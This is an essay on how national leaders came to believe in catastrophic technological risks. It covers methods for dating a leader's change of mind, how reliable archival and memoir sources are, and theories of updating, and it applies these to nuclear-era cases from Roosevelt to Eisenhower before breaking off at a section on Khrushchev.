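# How National Leaders Came to Believe in Catastrophic Technological Risks, and What This Suggests About AI

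## How a leader's change of mind can be recognised

Since 1945, presidents and prime ministers have had to judge new dangers from nuclear weapons, engineered germs, cyberattacks, climate change caused by industry and, most recently, advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors). Each poses a catastrophic technological risk, meaning a chance that the use of a technology, an accident with it or a loss of control over it will cause death or ruin on the scale of a nation or more. Some leaders (heads of state or government, not their ministers or aides) were already worried about one of these risks when they took office. Others were unconcerned at first but later spoke and acted as if the danger were among the largest they faced. Historians, advocates and the leaders themselves have attributed this change to a briefing, a film, a narrow escape or a trusted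 friend.

Before asking which of these changed a leader's mind, we need to know whether it changed, and roughly when. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe a belief, and the people best placed to report one, the leader and the leader's aides, usually have an interest in how the change is described.

### Belief, language and policy

A leader's private belief is how likely they think a disaster is and how bad they think it would be, and an update is a change in that belief. Public language is what the leader tells voters, parliaments and other governments. Policy is what the government does with money, law and force. It is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the others.

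Suppose a prime minister reads a secret paper in March and concludes that a laboratory-made virus could kill a tenth of her country's population. She tells nobody, because she fears causing panic, and changes no budget. In June a rival party starts campaigning on the subject, so she gives a speech calling engineered disease the gravest threat of the age, though her view has not changed since March. In October she approves a large vaccine stockpile, mainly because the factory is in a district she needs to win. A historian who had only her speeches would date her change of mind to June and credit the rival party, while one who had only the budgets would look for a cause in the autumn.

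Real records also show that leaders sometimes say one thing in public and another in private. O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why did they do that?*, cites the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V, who publicly justified a war on two Protestant states as punishment for breaking the peace but told his sister in a letter that it was about religion. O'Mahoney also reports that the political scientist Jonathan Renshon compared John F. Kennedy's recorded private discussions from the summer of 1962 with his public speech and found strikingly similar political beliefs in both. But Renshon was measuring Kennedy's general outlook on politics, not his estimate of one particular danger.

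A leader's appeals to history are ambiguous in the same way. *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy, 1994) lists four American presidents and a British prime minister who invoked the "lessons of Munich", the failed attempt to appease Hitler in 1938, in crises from Korea to the Persian Gulf. The memory of Munich may have shaped their decisions, or they may have already decided and wanted an argument that audiences would accept.

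### Four tests for an update

Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, says that anyone who claims an idea influenced a political decision must show that the decision-maker held the idea, that it came from somewhere other than the pressures of the moment, and that it shaped the choice. These requirements lead to four tests for recognising a leader's change of mind about a technology.

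1. Earlier belief: a record from before the supposed turning point fixes what the leader thought then.
2. Dated encounter: an identifiable event, such as a briefing, film, accident or conversation, brought the evidence to the leader.
3. Changed belief: in a record made at the time, the leader expresses the new view.
4. Costly conduct: the leader then did something that used up money, votes, allies or standing, and that the old belief would not have justified.

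A leader's earlier belief should be established from a record made at the time, because people who change their minds often misremember what they used to think. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) asked 128 students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, then seven to eleven weeks later gave them a one-sided article to read. Students whose article contradicted their view moved by about 1.8 points on a nine-point scale. When asked to recall their original answer, they placed it on average only 0.4 points from their new one, so they remembered roughly a quarter of the change. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost the same figures. These results suggest that a leader who says "I was always worried about this" may sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

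People can also exaggerate how much their views have changed. In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues (2026) questioned 243 American voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. Those who had voted for the losing candidate, Kamala Harris, later remembered predicting a less fair election than they actually had, which brought their remembered view closer to their present one. But they also overestimated how optimistic they had been, which made their loss of optimism seem greater. A leader describing a change of mind could well make this second error and remember being more complacent than they were. Neither study involved politicians, but it would be surprising if politicians remembered much better.

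Jacobs treats the search for an outside source of a leader's ideas as a hoop test, meaning that failing it seriously weakens a claim but passing it does not confirm one. In his example, Alastair Iain Johnston found that many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes before China's arms control policy shifted, but concluded that the ideas they met there did not cause the shift. A stronger design compares people who had the same interests but different experiences. Andrew Bennett did this for the Soviet and Russian military, which as an organisation stood to gain from foreign interventions. Veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were nonetheless among the strongest opponents within the military of the later war in Chechnya. To test the effect of a briefing, researchers could similarly compare ministers who attended it with colleagues who did not.

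The third test rules out retrospective accounts, in which a leader or aide describes a change of mind afterwards with no record from the time. A diary entry or minute from the following days is enough, but it is evidence only of what the leader believed then. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2023) describes a common pattern in which people readily accept a correction but then drift back towards their earlier belief. A leader's worried remark a year after seeing a film is therefore evidence of a lasting change in a way that a diary entry from the same night is not.

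Leaders can express alarm without giving anything up, so conduct that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of what they believe. Katagiri and Min (2018), using more than 18,000 declassified documents on the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, found that material actions shaped White House perceptions more than diplomatic messages did. This supports the point only by analogy, because those officials were judging Soviet intentions, not whether someone had sincerely changed their mind. Jacobs offers a more direct test, which is whether leaders keep acting on a professed belief when the incentives turn against it. He cites Judith Goldstein's history of American trade policy, in which presidents and Congress kept cutting tariffs after the Second World War even as the country's trade position worsened and industries lobbied hard for protection. This suggests that they meant what they said about free trade.

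This last test can miss a leader who believes in a danger but lacks the votes to act or thinks nothing useful can be done. The absence of a sacrifice is therefore decent evidence about policy but rather weak evidence about belief.

### Ranking the sources

Tapes and minutes are the most trustworthy sources, followed by diaries, released documents, memoirs, and aides' stories. This rough ranking depends mostly on how soon after the event someone made the record, and then on how much that person, or whoever released it, stood to gain by shaping it.

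Tapes preserve a leader's exact words, so historians can use them to check other sources. But they cover only some rooms, and a leader who installed the recorder knows that it is running. Most readers also rely on transcripts. An essay on History News Network cites a John F. Kennedy Library estimate that one hour of tape takes about a hundred hours to transcribe accurately. Published transcripts can also contain mistakes. Another History News Network article describes a Nixon transcript in which the historian Stanley Kutler joined part of a morning conversation in the Oval Office to a telephone call from the same evening.

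Minutes mislead mainly by omission. *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (Somers, 2023) describes an experiment in which 21 pairs of people talked and one member of each pair wrote notes straight afterwards. The notes were 91 percent accurate but contained only 24 percent of what the pair had said. A week later, the note-takers could recall 46 percent of the points they had written down and 9 percent of those they had not. Professional minute-takers who write during the meeting presumably do better. Still, minutes that record decisions tend to leave out a leader's muttered doubt or change of tone, and the people present are likely to forget such details soon afterwards.

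Scholars disagree about how much weight to give diaries and private letters. Jacobs trusts private statements more than public ones, because officials working something out together have reason to be candid. O'Mahoney replies that writers have incentives whatever their audience. Someone writing home wants to look good to the family, and the writer of an internal memo may hide idealistic motives behind hard-headed talk of national interest. O'Mahoney seems right that privacy alone does little to guarantee candour. But a diary also has an advantage over a memoir, because the diarist does not yet know how events will turn out.

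A released memo to a leader shows what the staff wrote, but not necessarily what the leader read or thought. It is also a selective record, because someone chose to keep and release it. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, gives an example of selective evidence in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, left among his papers a warning he gave on the first day of the 1962 missile crisis that bombing Cuba would kill a great many people. His biographer Arthur Schlesinger quoted it as proof that he had opposed military action from the start. But on the tape of the meeting, Robert Kennedy argues that bombing would be too weak and that the United States should invade.

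Memoirs give their authors the most room to revise their past positions. In *Thirteen Days*, his account of the same crisis, Robert Kennedy wrote that he had supported a naval blockade. Stern, the first person outside the president's crisis committee to hear the tapes, found that Robert Kennedy was still pressing for an invasion well after he had supposedly come round to the blockade. The book, published in 1969, still shapes how people tell the story.

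People can make this kind of error without a motive. Greenberg's *Flashbulb Memories* collects three accounts that George W. Bush gave, within five weeks, of how he learned of the first plane on 11 September 2001. In one, an adviser told him. In the other two, he saw the crash on television, which was impossible because no station had footage of it that morning. Greenberg attributes this to ordinary failure of memory, and cites a study in which 73 percent of people made the same mistake. Stories of a change of mind tend to be about shocking events, and Greenberg adds that memories of such events decay about as fast as everyday ones, while people remain confident in them.

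Aides' stories come last, and the best-studied aide is John Dean, Richard Nixon's counsel, who told the Senate in 1973 about conversations that Nixon had secretly taped. Dean gave vivid details, such as how the president rolled back his chair and leaned over to speak (quoted in Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin, 2018). In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared his testimony on two meetings with the transcripts and found that hardly a word of his description of how one of them began was true. Dean also tended to make his own part more central than it was, but he was right that there was a cover-up and about who had joined it. An aide who recalls the evening when the president "finally got it" may likewise be right that the president came to worry, but wrong about the evening and about who persuaded him.

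### Rival explanations

Almost every account of a leader's change of mind has four rival explanations. The simplest is that the leader already believed in the risk, and the encounter gave them an occasion to say so. Only a record of what the leader believed beforehand can rule this out.

Another possible explanation is that the change was politically useful. This is hard to rule out because, as Jacobs points out, voters tend to pick representatives who already agree with them, so conviction and self-interest lead to the same policy. The order of events sometimes helps to separate the two. In Jacobs's study of British pensions, ministers first proposed to build up a fund, although paying pensions out of current taxes would have been more popular. The fund was dropped from the plans only after a committee of civil servants, who had no elections to win, rejected it, so electoral advantage is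 a poor explanation in that case.

The leader may also have new advisers but the same beliefs. Jacobs describes how new appointees bring ideas into government, as they brought Keynesian economics into American agencies in the 1930s. A new adviser can rewrite the leader's speeches and decide which evidence and people reach the leader. The language and even the policy can then change while the leader's own estimate of the danger stays the same.

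Finally, someone may have improved the story later. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (2020) suggests how this can happen without lying. In its experiments, people who had split money with strangers later recalled being more generous than they were, even though accurate answers earned them money. This happened mainly among those who had given less than they themselves thought fair. A leader who ignored a warning for two years has a similar reason to recall taking it seriously.

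O'Mahoney's rule is to prefer whichever of these explanations fits several unrelated kinds of evidence: statements to different audiences, actions, and the incentives of the time. He would also take leaders at their word unless there is a specific reason for doubt. There often is a reason to doubt conversion stories, because they make the teller look good.

### The briefings nobody mentions

All of this concerns single cases, and a set of accurate cases can still mislead if failures are recorded less often than successes. Suppose experts brief leaders on some danger fifty times, and five of the briefings change a leader's mind. All five successes appear in speeches and memoirs, but only three of the forty-five failures leave any record. Someone who studies the surviving accounts will find that briefings worked in five cases out of eight, when the true rate was one in ten.

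Something like this probably happens with real leaders, but nobody can say how strong the effect is, because failed attempts to persuade them mostly go unrecorded. Boris Johnson's climate slides and Ronald Reagan's viewing of the television film *The Day After* are famous because of what people believe followed from them. A leader who sat through a presentation and thought no more of it has nothing to tell, and the expert who gave it may keep quiet in the hope of another invitation. The failures that do become known are also a skewed sample, since people mainly tell stories about disregarded warnings when the disaster then happened.

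A well-documented briefing that left a leader unmoved is therefore more useful evidence than another case of a leader who was persuaded. A subject's absence from the archives can also be evidence. Jacobs specifies that the records must be fairly complete and cover the meetings where the subject would have come up, and that the people present must have had reason to raise it. If a leader hears a grave warning and full minutes of the next six months never mention it, the warning probably did not change the leader's mind.

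How badly this distorts the picture depends on the kind of encounter. A briefing is an oral or written account of a risk that officials or outside experts prepare for a leader, and it usually leaves at least a diary entry or a set of slides. A demonstration is a test or display that shows an audience the danger in action, and an exercise is a rehearsal of a crisis in which officials, or the leader, play their own parts. Planning for either produces documents. Films, novels and private conversations produce almost none, so historians mostly know about those that somebody later thought important. Crises and accidents leave extensive records whether or not the leader learned anything from them.

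## What theories of political judgement predict

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, sets a standard for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to apply to odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A leader who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent has odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

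The prior odds are the leader's odds before hearing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not.

Suppose the leader who starts at 2 percent hears a warning that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Her odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.204, a probability of about 17 percent. If she distrusts the scientist who brings the warning and treats it as only 1.5 times as likely, her odds rise to about 0.031, a probability of about 3 percent.

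Distrust can do this even if the leader accepts every figure in the briefing. Suppose an honest scientist always warns of a real danger and warns of an unreal one a tenth of the time, which gives the ratio of ten. If the leader thinks there is a 63 percent chance that this scientist wants funding and would sound the alarm regardless, she should expect a warning about two-thirds of the time even when there is no danger, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Even a 10 percent suspicion would reduce the ratio to about 5, and she would then put the probability of danger at about 10 percent. Source credibility, meaning how far a leader thinks the person bringing the evidence is competent and has no agenda, can therefore matter as much as what the briefing contains.

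A leader's initial estimate also matters. A colleague who began at 20 percent and trusted the same warning would end at about 71 percent, and neither leader would have made a mistake. Disagreement after a briefing is therefore not evidence of bias. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) notes that the test for bias is whether people with the same prior beliefs and the same uncertainty respond differently to the same information. Scholars dispute how often people fail this test, and *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) challenges the common view that citizens take in political information selectively. No leader calculates probabilities this way, but the calculation provides a benchmark, and most theories of political judgement are claims about how leaders depart from it.

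### Why old beliefs survive new evidence

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in the theory. In odds terms, a leader's existing belief sets the prior and also shrinks the likelihood ratio the leader gives to evidence against it. Jervis drew partly on an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman asked people to identify playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit. Participants took longer to recognise a red spade than a normal card, and some at first mistook it for a normal one. After identifying one trick card, they recognised others much faster.

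Jervis does not think this makes leaders irrational, because nobody can revise a well-supported theory every time a fact fails to fit. He observes that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, and Neville Chamberlain, who was wrong, both fitted each Nazi action into their existing views. Similarly, a leader who was right about a dangerous technology may have been no more open to evidence than one who dismissed it.

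Jervis's predictions depart most clearly from Bayes' rule on the timing of evidence. Suppose a leader receives ten independent reports, each 1.26 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Together they multiply the odds of danger by about ten, so under Bayes' rule they should raise her estimate from 2 percent to 17 percent whether they come over ten months or in one afternoon. Jervis expects that over ten months she can explain away each report as it comes and stay near 2 percent, but that in one afternoon the conflict with her old view is much harder to miss. He offers this as a hypothesis and does not test it. If it is right, one long briefing should change more minds than a year of short memos containing the same facts.

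A leader may also lack the idea needed to make sense of the evidence. Jervis distinguishes between people who have never conceived of something, people who have but think it does not exist, and people who think it exists but not in the case before them. British leaders in the 1930s knew that a leader like Napoleon was possible but did not think Hitler was one. Jervis expects people who have never conceived of something to need the most rethinking, but not always the most time, because their early mistakes may be so bad that they quickly notice something is wrong. A government may not survive such mistakes with a technology that could kill millions.

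Leaders get many of their ideas from events they lived through, and Jervis thinks they give these events too much weight. Hitler's career made later statesmen readier to see other governments as aggressors, even though it did not make those governments more likely to be aggressors. The effect is usually stronger when the leader had a personal stake in the event. Anthony Eden left the British government in the 1930s because of his views, and events proved him right. Jervis suggests that this probably made him readier to see later opponents, such as Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, as another Hitler.

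By the same reasoning, a prime minister who lived through a laboratory accident should fear the next one more than a successor who has read a full report on it does, even if the report contains everything the prime minister knew. In *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, Reiter (1994) goes further and proposes that political lessons tend to come only from high-impact events such as large wars and depressions. This is a serious problem for catastrophic risks, because the lesson would come too late to prevent the catastrophe that taught it. People usually learn about hazards through small failures, but Levy remarks that deliberately accepting small losses in order to learn suits managers better than statesmen facing threats to national security.

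### Vivid impressions and large numbers

Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to learn how leaders judged the intentions of rival states. She studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany, and how the United States judged the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term. Intelligence agencies inferred intentions mainly from counts of weapons, the subject they knew best. Leaders seldom relied on these counts. They gave more weight to the rival's actions and to vivid information, which is concrete, close at hand and emotionally engaging. They gave the most weight to their own impressions from meeting the other side's leaders.

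Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at four summits and wrote of a "chemistry" between them that was close to friendship. By mid-1988 he had stopped seeing Soviet aims as expansionist, about a year before the American intelligence agencies revised their estimates. Reagan's former defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never changed his mind, possibly because he had much less contact with Soviet leaders.

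The meetings only partly explain Reagan's change. In December 1985, a month after the first summit, he was still saying in public and in private that Gorbachev was dedicated to traditional Soviet goals. By Yarhi-Milo's own account, two events in 1988 finally persuaded him: the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections and other reforms. She concludes that his personal impressions gave him a context for understanding these actions. This seems right, and it means that a vivid encounter may influence a leader mainly by making later evidence believable.

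Vivid impressions can also mislead. Chamberlain and his ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, relied on personal impressions and Hitler's private assurances when they judged that his aims were limited. So we can infer little about whether a danger was real from how deeply an encounter moved a leader.

Yarhi-Milo studied judgements about people, whom leaders can meet, so applying her work to technology requires some extrapolation. For a technology, the nearest equivalents to a face-to-face meeting are probably a demonstration, a film or a talk with a frightened scientist. If her finding carries over, these should influence leaders more than statistics of equal or better quality, and leaders should often change their minds at different times from their own experts.

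Statistics about disasters may also do little to move people. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. One death can matter enormously to people who barely notice the difference between 80,000 deaths and 90,000, and their concern may even fall as the numbers rise. He calls this psychic numbing. In an experiment that Slovic published in 2007 with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people who read about one hungry girl in Africa gave about twice as much to charity as people who read statistics about millions. That result is in doubt, because a larger replication published in 2023 found no such difference.

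Numbing would affect how bad a disaster seems to a leader, not how likely it seems. A president could accept an estimate of 100 million deaths and still react much as she would to an estimate of 1 million. An adviser who wanted to worry her would then do better to describe what would happen to one city she knows than to cite a higher death toll.

### New means and new ends

Leaders who do learn from evidence may learn different things. Levy distinguishes learning better means to an existing goal from learning that changes the goal. Suppose a president finds out that missile-warning computers give false alarms far more often than she thought. She may order better computers and keep the same war plans. Or she may conclude that no country can safely keep missiles ready to launch, and make it her goal to get rid of them. Her estimate of the chance of an accidental war could be the same in both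 cases.

Changing the means of pursuing a goal is usually cheaper and upsets fewer people than changing the goal, and a leader has little reason to question the goal while the new means seem to be working. We should therefore expect most frightened leaders to add safeguards, and only a few to give up a weapon or an industry.

Levy also counts drawing the wrong lesson as learning, because people who do so change policy too. By this definition, a leader alarmed by an exaggerated film has learned. But leaders can learn only from what reaches them. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge's argument that the American government failed to learn from the Bay of Pigs, its disastrous attempt to invade Cuba in 1961, partly because subordinates who told the truth put themselves at risk. A gatekeeper, an adviser who controls which evidence and people reach the leader, may have the same reason to hold back bad news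 about a technology.

### Remedies and costs

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments leave a known problem alone for years and then act on it within months. He described three streams that run largely separately: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists have developed, and political events such as elections and shifts in the public mood. Now and then a disaster or a new administration brings the streams together. Advocates with a proposal ready then have a short time to present it as a solution to the problem.

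Kingdon's theory is about policy, but an available remedy may also affect what a leader believes. Jervis suggests that people are especially sensitive to evidence of grave danger if they think they can protect themselves once they detect it. To separate a remedy's effect on belief from its effect on policy, we would need to know what leaders thought of a danger before anyone offered them a workable plan.

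How leaders judge the evidence for a danger may also depend on how burdensome the remedy would be. In motivated reasoning, people weigh evidence by whether they welcome its conclusion. If leaders reason this way, they should resist warnings that threaten their allies or programmes. Jervis is sceptical, because he thinks much apparent wishful thinking comes from people's expectations rather than their desires. In 1968, for example, the American government would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but it took ambiguous signs to mean that North Vietnam was not.

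Yet Jervis also noticed that, in the American debate over banning nuclear tests, people's views on separate questions fitted together suspiciously well. Supporters of a ban tended to believe that fallout was very harmful, that more tests would bring little technical progress and that a ban would help peace. Opponents tended to disagree on each point. The harm done by fallout has no bearing on how much engineers would learn from another test, so some of these beliefs probably came from a wish to avoid hard trade-offs. We should be a little suspicious when a leader calls a danger remote and the remedy both useless and too burdensome, even though all three claims may be true.

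### Whether a leader's beliefs matter

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that a leader's beliefs make no difference to policy. Every president inherits armed rivals, ministries with budgets to defend and voters with jobs to protect. Giving up a weapon that a rival keeps is dangerous, so a leader horrified by nuclear war may build much the same arsenal as one who rarely thinks about it. John Mearsheimer, whose theory of offensive realism takes this argument furthest, holds that states must assume the worst about one another because they have no authority above them.

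The office people hold may even shape what they believe. Jervis cites an experiment in which DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave executives from different departments the same data and asked what would be best for the company as a whole. Their answers strongly reflected the departments they came from.

The usual reply is to compare people who faced the same circumstances but reacted differently. *Hawks to Doves* (Ziv, 2008) compares four Israeli prime ministers, drawing on archives and 54 interviews. Shimon Peres, who had pioneered Israel's nuclear programme, came to favour compromise with the Palestinians, and Yitzhak Rabin later moved the same way, though less far. Menachem Begin and Yitzhak Shamir witnessed the same international and domestic events but remained hawks. Ziv argues that Peres and Rabin changed because they were more open to new information and better at seeing several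 sides of a situation.

This is good evidence that circumstances do not dictate beliefs. It is weaker evidence about why leaders change their minds, because the people who were asked how open-minded Peres was already knew that he had changed his. It also does not show that policy follows belief. Begin, whom Ziv counts among the hawks who did not change, signed the peace treaty with Egypt in 1979 and gave back the Sinai. Ziv accepts that outside events and domestic politics allow or prompt a leader to change.

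Yarhi-Milo's cases offer some evidence against the narrower claim that officials believe whatever suits their office. Weinberger and Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, both kept defending their views of the Soviet Union long after leaving their departments.

The sceptic's case is probably strongest for weapons that a rival could exploit, and weaker where a government can act alone at modest cost, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A handful of cases is too few to show whether the sceptic is right, which is one reason to look also at data on leaders' life histories and at experiments with officials.

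### Five predictions

1. Leaders will respond more to demonstrations, films, personal meetings and events they lived through than to written estimates that contain as much information. A leader whose mind changed after reading a dry memo would count against this.
2. The same evidence will move a leader further when it comes from someone the leader thinks is competent and has nothing to gain.
3. Leaders will move further when the danger fits something they already believe. When it does not, evidence that arrives all at once will do more than the same evidence in small pieces.
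4. Leaders will take a danger more seriously when someone also offers a workable way to reduce it, and policy will change mainly when such a plan meets a political opening.
5. Leaders will resist a warning more when accepting it would cost them votes, allies or a favoured programme. Those who accept it anyway will tend to choose new safeguards over new goals.

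## Scientists and officials brief leaders on nuclear weapons

The scientists who gave the earliest warnings about nuclear weapons had to find their own way of reaching a leader. In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. Alexander Sachs, an economist who had advised Roosevelt, took it to the White House on 11 October. In the letter, the two physicists warned that uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible. They asked for an official link between the government and physicists working in the field, a supply of uranium ore and help paying for experiments.

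Sachs read a summary aloud to Roosevelt because, as he later told a Senate committee, he wanted the president to hear the material rather than read it. By his account, Roosevelt said the aim was to stop the Nazis from blowing America up, and told an aide that this required action. Sachs testified in November 1945, when he had good reason to exaggerate his role in a famous success. But Roosevelt wrote to Einstein on 19 October 1939 that he had found the information important enough to set up a board to investigate it, which supports Sachs's main claim that the president decided to act.

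The board's first grant was only $6,000. Roosevelt backed a large effort two years later, in October 1941, after Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's military research, told him that British scientists thought a bomb was feasible. Sachs had interested the president in the possibility of a bomb at almost no cost, and Roosevelt made the expensive decision after he had better evidence.

When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill on 16 May 1944, he wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project before using the weapon. Bohr expected the bomb to work and other countries to build their own, and he wanted the three countries to agree on controls before an arms race began. Churchill had already written "on no account" beside a similar suggestion from one of his ministers. He spent much of the half-hour meeting arguing with his science adviser,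 Lord Cherwell. When Bohr asked whether he might write to him, Churchill said he would be honoured but hoped the letter would not be about politics.

Churchill did not doubt the physics, but by Bohr's account he thought the new weapon was just a bigger bomb and would raise no problem he and Roosevelt could not settle themselves. Roosevelt gave Bohr a friendlier hearing in August 1944, and Bohr left believing that the president agreed with him. A few weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note in which they rejected the idea of telling other countries about the bomb and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Jensen (2021) recounts that in the same note they agreed only that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against Japan. Stalin already had spies inside the project. Churchill came to fear nuclear war only after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954.

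J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, met President Harry Truman on 25 October 1945. Truman wanted help with a bill to control atomic energy at home, but Oppenheimer wanted international control to come first. Oppenheimer then said he felt he had blood on his hands. Six months later, Truman complained in a letter about a "cry-baby scientist" who had spent most of his visit wringing his hands. The letter is good evidence that the remark annoyed Truman, but other details, such as Truman offering a handkerchief, come from later retellings that disagree with one another.

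Oppenheimer's visit to Truman failed even though Truman already shared much of his fear of the bomb. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki was bombed, Truman told his cabinet that he had halted atomic attacks because he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people, according to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace. He had also proposed talks on international control three weeks before Oppenheimer's visit. In July 1948, when defence officials asked him to hand custody of the bombs to the armed services, he refused. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) quotes the diary of David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, in which Truman says "this isn't a military weapon" and that it kills women and children.

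Sachs probably succeeded because he asked for little and because his remedy served a goal Roosevelt already had, keeping ahead of Germany. Bohr and Oppenheimer wanted leaders to adopt a new goal and share control of a weapon that gave their countries a huge advantage. Trust also mattered. Roosevelt knew Sachs, whereas Churchill suspected Bohr of leaking secrets, partly because a Russian physicist had invited Bohr to Moscow. But three meetings are too few to separate these causes, since the man with the easiest request was also the one the leader knew best.

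### Eisenhower and the casualty estimates

By the 1950s officials were giving presidents detailed estimates of what a nuclear war would do. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and highly secret group within the US National Security Council, played out an imaginary war with the Soviet Union each year and calculated the losses on both sides. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) published summaries of its reports, along with one by a forerunner. The main estimates of deaths were:

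| Report | American deaths | Deaths on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 (forerunner) | up to 9.6 million, in industrial areas | none published |
| 1957 | 46 to 85 million | none published |
| 1958 | 50 million | 196 million in the Soviet Union, China and their allies |
| 1959 | 60 million within a year | 96 million in the Soviet Union |
| 1961 | 48 to 71 million at once | 67 million in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China |

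The estimates rose after 1954 partly because the Soviet Union was acquiring more and larger weapons. A president who became more worried during these years may simply have been responding to the growing danger.

Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, at first talked about the bomb as a usable weapon. According to an essay on History News Network, he wrote in his diary early on that nuclear weapons would now count as just another weapon. In the 1954–55 crisis over islands that China was shelling in the Taiwan Strait, he said publicly that they could be "used as a bullet or anything else". Burr and Kimball report in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (2022) that the crisis led him and his advisers to conclude that such threats worked.

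In January 1956 a retired general, Harold George, briefed Eisenhower on the likely results of a hypothetical Soviet attack that July. Eisenhower's diary entry of 23 January describes two versions of the war. In the first, the United States had almost no warning. Its economy collapsed, the federal government was wiped out, and about 65 percent of the population needed medical care that most could not get. In the second, the country had a month's warning, but its losses were about as bad. The Soviet Union suffered roughly three times as much damage, yet Eisenhower found the picture appalling and wrote that Americans would be digging themselves out of ashes. The only way he could see to reduce the losses was to attack first during the month of warning, which he dismissed as contrary to American tradition and practically impossible.

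Eisenhower probably realised how terrible nuclear war would be before the briefing, although his diary entry, written privately that day, looks like the record of a conversion. At a National Security Council meeting in 1954, according to notes quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Some National Security Lessons from the Past*, he said the country was for the first time "frightened at the prospect of an atomic war". About a year before Eisenhower's entry, his press secretary, James Hagerty, recorded in his own diary what appears to be Eisenhower's description of the panic in American cities if they were bombed, with police and fire services unable to cope. And in his *1956 State of the Union* message, less than three weeks before the briefing, Eisenhower reported that the leaders at the 1955 Geneva summit had all agreed that nuclear war would be "an intolerable disaster".

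The briefing may instead have changed Eisenhower's view of whether preparation could save the country. Planners had hoped that early warning would sharply reduce the losses, but General George told him that even a month's warning would make little difference. That April, ten weeks after the briefing, Eisenhower wrote in a letter that the problem was no longer "man against man or nation against nation" but "man against war", a remark that opens the Claremont Review of Books' *A New Look at the New Look*. In the same letter he made clear that neither side could win, arguing that war implies a contest and that destroying the enemy while committing suicide is hardly a contest.

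His conduct changed more slowly. In August 1958 China began shelling the islands again, and this time Eisenhower told his commanders that if fighting broke out they could use only conventional weapons at first. Burr and Kimball report, from a British telegram, that in September he told the British foreign secretary that using nuclear weapons meant crossing "a completely different line". His order to the commanders is the strongest evidence that he had changed his mind, because it limited what his forces could do in a real crisis. But it came more than two years after the diary entry, and by then he had heard several more estimates. In February 1957 a panel warned the Council that 50 million casualties might cause "national disintegration" unless the public was much better prepared, according to a document reproduced by ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

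Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower's alarm guided his policy. The journalist Evan Thomas argues in *Ike's Bluff* that Eisenhower threatened to use weapons he never intended to use, in order to prevent any war. The Claremont Review of Books replies that the same quotations could also mean that his peaceful remarks were the deception, or that he was confused. The History News Network essay quotes him telling congressional leaders that the prospect of nuclear war should not "render us hysterical" and that the country must be willing to push "its whole stack of chips into the pot". Thomas's reading fits the 1958 order best, because Eisenhower gave the order privately to his own side, where a show of reluctance would have deceived no enemy. But the order concerned a clash over small islands, and Eisenhower may still have been ready to fight a general nuclear war if the Soviet Union began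 one.

Eisenhower's objection to the destruction described in the November 1958 briefing helped to produce one of the most destructive war plans ever written. The subcommittee described a Soviet attack with 553 nuclear weapons and an American reply whose targets included every city with more than 25,000 people. Moscow alone would receive 100 megatons, the explosive force of 100 million tons of TNT. Eisenhower, who had asked for the study to include cities, said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and that it would be wrong to require "a 100 per cent pulverization of the Soviet Union". He ordered a new study of which targets would best deter an attack. The study recommended striking both military forces and cities, and it became the basis of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, the American plan for general nuclear war.

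In November 1960, Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, came back from the planners' headquarters and told him that the new plan called for far more destruction than necessary. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, Eisenhower told his naval aide that the presentation had frightened the devil out of him. He still approved the plan within weeks.

### Khrushchev's sleepless nights

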